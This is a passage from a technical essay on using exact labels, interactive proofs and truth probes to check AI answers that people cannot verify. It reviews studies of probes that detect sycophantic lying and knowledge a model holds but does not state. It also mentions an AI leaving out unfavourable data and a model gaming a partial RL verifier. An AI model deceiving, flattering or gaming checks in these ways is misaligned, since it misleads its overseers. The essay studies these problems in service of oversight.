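For a trillion bits and ε = one in a million, both 1/ε and εm are a million, so the verifier can do far less work than reading everything would take. However, the proof shows only that changing at most one bit in a million would be enough to give the data set the property. The theorem also assumes that the data set is fixed and that the verifier can read any bit it chooses.

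Often the verifier can't choose and only receives random samples. Suppose a source produces numbers between one and a trillion. A prover claims that only half of the possible numbers ever occur, each equally often, while the alternative is that all of them are equally likely. On its own, the verifier learns almost nothing until numbers begin to repeat, which takes on the order of a million samples. A prover who knows which numbers occur can convince it with a few hundred, in the same way as with the two graphs:

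1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin. For heads it takes a new sample from the source, and for tails it picks a number between one and a trillion at random.
2. It sends the number to the prover, who says whether it came from the source.
3. They repeat this 500 times, and the verifier accepts the claim if at least 313 answers are right.

If the claim is true, the prover can answer "source" exactly when the number is one of those that occur. It will then be right about every sample from the source and half of the other numbers, which is 75% overall. If all numbers are equally likely, samples from the source look the same as the other numbers, so any prover is right with probability one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 250 samples from the source are enough to keep the verifier's chance of a wrong conclusion below one in a million in either case, however large the range of numbers is.

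For other properties, a prover reduces the number of samples by less. Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum proved in 2022 that a prover who knows the whole distribution can convince a verifier of approximately how many different values occur, or how far the distribution is from uniform. For N possible values, the verifier needs √N samples, up to logarithmic factors, while estimating these quantities without a prover takes on the order of N/log N. For a trillion values, that is roughly a million samples instead of 36 billion, ignoring constant factors.

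Researchers can also test a learned model by checking a random sample of its answers, as they would with a batch of labels from an outside firm. This takes far fewer examples than training the model, but they need correct labels for the sample, and the model must be final before they draw the sample.

It is harder to verify that no other model of the same type would do much better, because researchers can't test every alternative. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff found that for one family of models, a verifier with a prover's help needs far fewer examples to check this than it takes to learn a good model, but for another family it needs almost as many.

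All these results for samples assume that the verifier draws the samples independently from the distribution in question and that the prover can't influence them. If an AI both gathers the data and makes the claim, it could leave out records that count against the claim, and the proof would then be valid only for the remaining records.

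## How near do these labels come to the questions nobody can check?

The questions with exact labels are close to the uncheckable ones in difficulty and sometimes in logical form, but they are all about formal objects such as formulas, games and programs. Researchers therefore have to test whether a signal chosen with these labels also distinguishes true from false answers on other subjects. Such tests have had mixed results so far, and most use questions that people can answer.

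Overseers would like to ask an AI system questions such as these:

- Does this plan have a harmful effect that its description leaves out?
- Is this model withholding something relevant?
- Do these experiments justify the conclusion that a safety method will still work on a larger model?

The effects of a plan depend on machines and people that nobody can describe completely. To determine whether a model is withholding something, researchers would need to know what it represents, which is what they wanted the labels for. Two competent reviewers can agree on every result of an experiment and still disagree about how far the results generalize. Researchers eventually learn the answers to some of these questions, for example when the cameras go dark, but too late.

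### The labels side by side

For a label to be useful, its chance of error must be known, the model must contain knowledge of the answer, the truth must differ from rival signals, and the question must resemble the ones nobody can check. The table shows which of these requirements each kind of label meets. The entries on what knowledge a model could contain are estimates, and the error figures don't account for bugs.

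| Question and method | Chance of a wrong label | Could a model know the answer? | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this formula satisfiable? (certificate) | 0 | For small or regular formulas | Known error |
| Is this chess ending a win? (endgame table) | 0 | Chess networks often, language models seldom | Known error, disagreement; knowledge in chess networks |
| What does this long program output? (rerun, or two workers) | 0, if one of the two workers is honest | Seldom, once the program runs for more than a second | Known error |
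| Do more than half of all assignments satisfy this formula? (sampling) | Below one in a million | If the formula has regularities | Known error |
| Can this controller ever open both doors? (interactive proof) | At most one in four million | For small controllers | Known error, knowledge; disagreement if the rules are misleading; resemblance in form |
| Would this lawyer call at least 75% of the clauses fair? (random checks of a prover's list) | Below one in a million | Probably | Known error, knowledge; some resemblance |
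| Do most studies support this drug? (debate with a human judge) | Not known for a single label | Often | Knowledge, resemblance |
| Does this plan have a hidden harmful effect? | No label | Possibly | |

The controller comes closest to meeting all four. The contract is closer in subject to the uncheckable questions, but its label records a person's opinion, so the label can't be used to distinguish what is true from what people believe.

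### What hard formal questions share with safety questions

Labels for chess endings that strong players misjudge can separate the truth from human belief, unlike labels for simple facts. Some of the formal questions also have the same logical form as a safety question. "Does any input make this system fail?" and "Does this plan cause harm in any situation?" both ask whether at least one bad case exists, so "no" is the harder answer to prove. A signal that only tracks whether the text mentions danger would often be wrong on both.

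Some formal questions are also safety questions that an overseer would want answered for their own sake. One example is whether a set of access rules could ever let an AI agent delete its own logs. If the rules are written in software and the question is about the software alone, a model checker can answer it exactly.

Some evidence also suggests that a signal can carry over from formal statements to a safety question. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored 0.87, higher than any method trained on a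 set of command sequences in which at least 99% were safe.

The same procedure scored only 0.67 with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. An unsupervised probe trained on a balanced set of command sequences reached 0.75, so the small model contained information that the number probe missed. Anyone can check which of two numbers is larger, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels for harder questions would have helped.

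### How many labels it takes to choose a signal

Suppose researchers have ten candidate signals. One tracks the truth perfectly, and each of the others differs from it on a share d of the questions. The researchers draw n questions at random, obtain trusted labels and discard every signal that gets one wrong. A particular false signal survives with probability (1 − d)^n, so the chance that any of the nine survives is at most

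9(1 − d)^n.

The table shows how many labels are needed to bring this down to 1%, and what they cost if each takes one core-hour at the price used earlier.

| Share of questions on which a false signal differs | Labels needed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 133 | $8 |
| 1% | 677 | $40 |
| 0.1% | about 6,800 | $403 |
| 0 | no number is enough | |

The number of candidates matters much less than how often they differ. With 1,000 candidates and a difference of 5%, 225 labels are enough.

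Researchers can avoid needing most of these labels by first comparing the signals with each other, which takes no labels. If two remaining signals answer a question differently, its label eliminates at least one of them, so nine labels chosen this way are enough to reduce ten signals to one. When a false signal differs from the truth on only 0.1% of questions, researchers have to search about 1,000 questions to find a disagreement, but they need only one label.

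Real signals make mistakes even when they track the truth, so researchers can't discard a signal at its first error. If the best of ten candidates is right 90% of the time, the other nine are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, researchers need about 800 randomly sampled labels to pick the best one with 99% confidence.

The labels also have to be much more reliable than debate verdicts might be. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a signal that tracked the truth perfectly would have a 0.1% chance of matching all 133 labels. Counting each signal's mismatches, instead of discarding it after the first, would solve that unless the wrong labels follow the mistakes people make, in which case the count would favour the human simulator.

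These numbers apply only to the kind of question tested. A signal that matches 133 labels on formulas is probably wrong about fewer than 5% of similar formulas, but it could still be wrong about most plans.

Number comparisons show how a false signal can fit every label. The signal "the first number is the larger one" is always right on statements like "x is larger than y" but always wrong on statements like "x is smaller than y". According to *How High Is 0.6?*, published probes trained on the first kind and tested on the second were right 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion. The smaller model's probe had probably learned something close to the false signal.

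A probe trained on both kinds of comparison can't rely on which number comes first. In both models, such probes were right 97% of the time on statements about Spanish–English translation. A classifier trained only on the wording of the comparisons was right 49% of the time. Exposing the false signal would have required labels of the second kind, but only a few.

### A signal that predicts the checking procedure

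A signal that predicts the checking procedure's output is harder to expose, because the procedure very rarely errs on labelled questions and so the signal fits practically every label.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that learns to judge whether code is correct. The labels come from an engineer, who is right about all the code used in training, so the system earns the same reward for predicting whether code is correct as for predicting the engineer's verdict. The two predictions differ only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues add that the evaluator, here the engineer, doesn't have to be a person.

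Suppose a model checker evaluates a cleaning robot's plan for a server room. The formal description lists every step that can switch a camera off, and the plan includes none of them. But the robot will leave a ladder in front of the lens. The model checker outputs that the cameras stay on. A signal that predicts this output rates the plan as safe, while a signal that tracks the truth would indicate that nobody can see the room.

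A language model trained only on ordinary text is unlikely to represent what a particular model checker would output. A model trained with rewards from automatic checkers is more likely to represent the checker's output. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. An answer with only that pair right earned as much reward as a fully correct one. The researchers could tell the two apart because they had a second set of labels for the whole answer, which doesn't exist for an uncheckable question.

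Researchers can rule out some signals that predict a procedure's output rather than the truth by taking labels from several procedures. There is no reason to expect a signal that predicts endgame tables to fit the labels for airlock controllers. Researchers can also use a procedure with known faults. An endgame table that includes only promotions to a queen gets some positions wrong, and on those positions a signal that predicts the table will differ from one that predicts the truth.

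Labels for simple facts help too. A human simulator fits the labels for facts about cities but fails on chess positions that experts misjudge. A signal that predicts a chess table fits the positions but doesn't apply to cities. Requiring a signal to fit both sets rules out both of these. However, a combination that follows human belief about the world and the relevant procedure for formal questions would fit every label, however many researchers collect, and still miss the ladder. Truth may be simpler to read off than this combination, but researchers would have to test that in each model.

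Friedl and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem about when correct feedback rewards honesty. They call an answer truthful if it is right, and honest if the system gives it the highest probability. An honest answer can be wrong because the system may be mistaken. But if a system is in a position to work out the answer and is capable enough, its honest answers are always right, so rewarding right answers also rewards honest ones.

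This gives another reason to avoid questions too hard for the model. On a random formula with 300 variables, the model's best guess is wrong about as often as it is right, so an exact label penalises a signal that faithfully reports the guess. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. This is easy to arrange for a formal question, which defines all its variables. But "harm" and "withholding" may not correspond to any single thing the model represents. A signal could then pass every formal test even if no clear fact determines how it should answer the safety question.

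### From easy questions to harder ones

The best-known experiment on hard questions, from 2023, uses the models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. Mallen and colleagues built 12 sets of questions and fine-tuned eight models on each, for a total of 96 models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

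They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts that named Alice. Then they tested the probes on the hardest quarter, in prompts that named Bob. The score was the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

(probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

All three terms are AUROC values, measured against the correct answers. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 75% of the gap on average, and 89% without the change in difficulty.

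Results varied widely around that average. The same method recovered 88% for multiplication and 81% for addition, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for school science questions. Results also depended on the training examples. The unsupervised probe that looks for opposite values on a statement and its negation recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all questions, including those in Bob's prompts.

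These results show that a probe can recover an answer that the model contains but doesn't output, even on questions harder than the ones it trained on. But each probe was trained and tested on the same subject. A probe tested on hard additions had trained on easy additions, whereas a probe trained on labels from a model checker would have to work on plans. The hard questions were also hard only relative to the rest of the set. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number, and anyone with a calculator could check the sum.

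### From formal statements to facts

More recent experiments have trained probes on one subject and tested them on another. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52, half of them wrong, and applied it to simple statements about cities. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.96. It rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model whether the statement was correct. With that kind of prompt, a probe trained on calculations with two operations reached 0.96.

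The same probes were much worse at harder arithmetic. The one trained on a single operation lost a lot of accuracy on calculations with two operations, and the one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The probes therefore transferred better from arithmetic to geography than from easy arithmetic to slightly harder arithmetic. Part of the reason may be that a small model can't do the longer calculations before it has to answer, in which case no probe could find the result.

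A lack of knowledge doesn't explain everything, though. A probe trained to check how many of two cities lie in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the model's activations did contain usable information. Poulis and colleagues suspect that with two cities the model compares both facts directly, without counting. If a change in how the model reaches an answer can make a probe fail, exact labels for questions about as hard as the uncheckable ones might be more useful than labels for easy questions, but the questions would also have to require a similar kind of reasoning.

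Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of subjects with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They wrote statements that are true by definition, by logic, as facts about the world or within a work of fiction, and added short descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these five types also worked well on the other four, including probes trained on logic and tested on facts about the world.

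Training a probe on carefully chosen simple statements can even work better than training it on the questions of interest. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested probes on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In a model with 8 billion parameters, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU questions. Researchers who can't label the target questions may therefore lose less than one would expect.

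### Where probes stop working

Other studies find very little carry-over. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answer was right. Probes trained on one general-knowledge set worked on the others, but probes trained on mathematics or biology mostly worked only within their own subject. Training a probe on all the other sets at once didn't fix this.

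*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. On three other sets, the probes' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several sets together raised the scores for three of the models by 23 to 42 percentage points. Variety in the training questions therefore seems to matter a lot, which favours collecting trusted labels from many kinds of formal question rather than a very large number from one kind.

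The studies partly measure different things. Poulis and colleagues study statements written by someone other than the model, as do Ying and colleagues in their work on five truth types. Azizian and colleagues study whether the model has just answered a question correctly, which a probe can predict from how difficult or familiar the question is. Signs of difficulty in biology may differ from those in arithmetic.

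Two probes can work on each other's questions even when their directions are nearly perpendicular, although researchers often use the angle between directions to support claims about carry-over. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from three question sets in five models and found them close to perpendicular, with cosines never above 0.31 and mostly below 0.17 in size. However, Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine explained only 56% of the variation in how well their probes carried over. Most of the 8,192 dimensions in their model hardly varied between statements, so differences there have little effect on a probe's output. An adjusted cosine, which weighted each direction in activation space by how much the activations varied along it, explained 98%.

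Predictors can also do well on mechanically produced labels by relying on false signals. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) used test suites to label programs as correct or incorrect. They tested how well probes and other predictors carried over between LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a collection of practical tasks. The predictors carried over fairly well when judging programs, but largely because they recognised problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking several solutions to the same problem.

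A label set can prevent this by pairing a "yes" case with a "no" case for the same question, as with the two airlock controllers that differ in a single rule. A signal that tracks difficulty would give both controllers about the same score, so it could classify only one of them correctly.

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's own verdict on a program was right, but none of the methods did this reliably from one collection to the other. When only the programming language changed, the most robust method for one of the two models was a probe restricted to the part of the activations that controls the verdict. It beat a simpler predictor, the probability the model assigned to its own "yes" or "no", by 0.09 AUROC, but the advantage wasn't consistent for the other model. Looking for signals that the model uses may therefore help, though not dependably.

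### Questions about what a model withholds

A model can contain answers that it never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or who someone's spouse is. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a probe to rank right answers above wrong ones. The probe did so more often than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 answers was right.

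When choosing questions for trusted labels, researchers can therefore include ones the model answers incorrectly, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. But the models had no apparent reason to hide a spouse's name, and the probe had trained on other questions about the same four kinds of fact. So although the experiment shows that knowledge can fail to reach a model's output, it doesn't show that a probe could catch a model concealing it.

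Ying and colleagues tested something closer to this case, which they call sycophantic lying. They asked a model a science question, recorded its answer, and then asked again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting these lies, barely better than chance.

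The probes failed equally on a test in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected a false statement. The results suggest that the probes had partly learned what is expected in a conversation, which usually matches the truth.

A probe trained on all the subjects together, including both kinds of lie, did well on all of them, so the model does contain a direction that works across these subjects. But the researchers needed labels for the lies to find it, which they got by comparing the model's two answers. If a model withholds something from the start, there is no honest first answer to compare. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may not use this direction to decide what to output.

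In a separate comparison, probes trained on other types of truth scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lies before the model was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterward. Researchers who use trusted labels to choose a signal should therefore check it again whenever developers train the model further.

### An experiment that would measure their value

All this evidence concerns signals chosen with labels that people could have supplied themselves. A direct experiment would choose signals with and without the hard exact labels, then compare them on questions whose answers the researchers know but have set aside. It could work like this:

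1. Researchers prepare target questions that stand in for the uncheckable ones. For example, they plant side effects in plans or train models to conceal a fact. They lock the answers away.
2. They assemble a shortlist of signals for each model. It includes deliberate rivals, such as a probe trained on what people believe and one trained on the output of a faulty checker.
3. They choose a signal from the shortlist using simple facts alone. They repeat the choice with some of the facts replaced by easy formal questions, and again with those replaced by hard ones that have exact labels. The total number of labels stays the same.
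4. They choose once more with labels for some of the target questions, which shows the best result they could hope for.
5. They unlock the remaining answers and compare how often each chosen signal is right.

The comparison with easy formal questions is essential. If adding any arithmetic to a set of facts improves the choice, researchers can write the sums themselves and don't need solvers or provers. What the hard labels add is

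(hard − easy)/(target − easy),

where each term is the accuracy of the signal chosen with that kind of label. If the signals were right 70% of the time with easy formal questions, 76% with hard ones and 90% with target labels, the hard labels would have closed 30% of the gap.

The experiment would need many models, because each model gives only one choice per set of labels, and a good choice can be luck. If the hard labels led to the better signal in 15 of 20 models and to the worse signal in the other five, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The models would also have to contain the answers, which researchers could arrange by fine-tuning them as Mallen and colleagues did.

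Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but Canavan and colleagues ran something close to the selection step. They took 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the directions along which the activations varied most, and weighted each by how well it did on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these easy questions received about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance, but only 2.7 times the weight of a probe with 0.8. The method therefore favored good probes over useless ones much more strongly than over slightly weaker ones.

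They tested it against signals that are easier to find in the activations than truth. One test used politicians' statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the verdicts of most methods still matched political leaning better. Only combinations of the directions with the most variation avoided this. Overall, combining probes improved some results but wasn't reliable.

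The study's easy questions were simple number comparisons, and none of their labels came from long computations, endgame tables or interactive proofs. Replacing those comparisons with harder questions that have exact labels would be a small change to the study, and would give a first indication of whether the extra difficulty helps.
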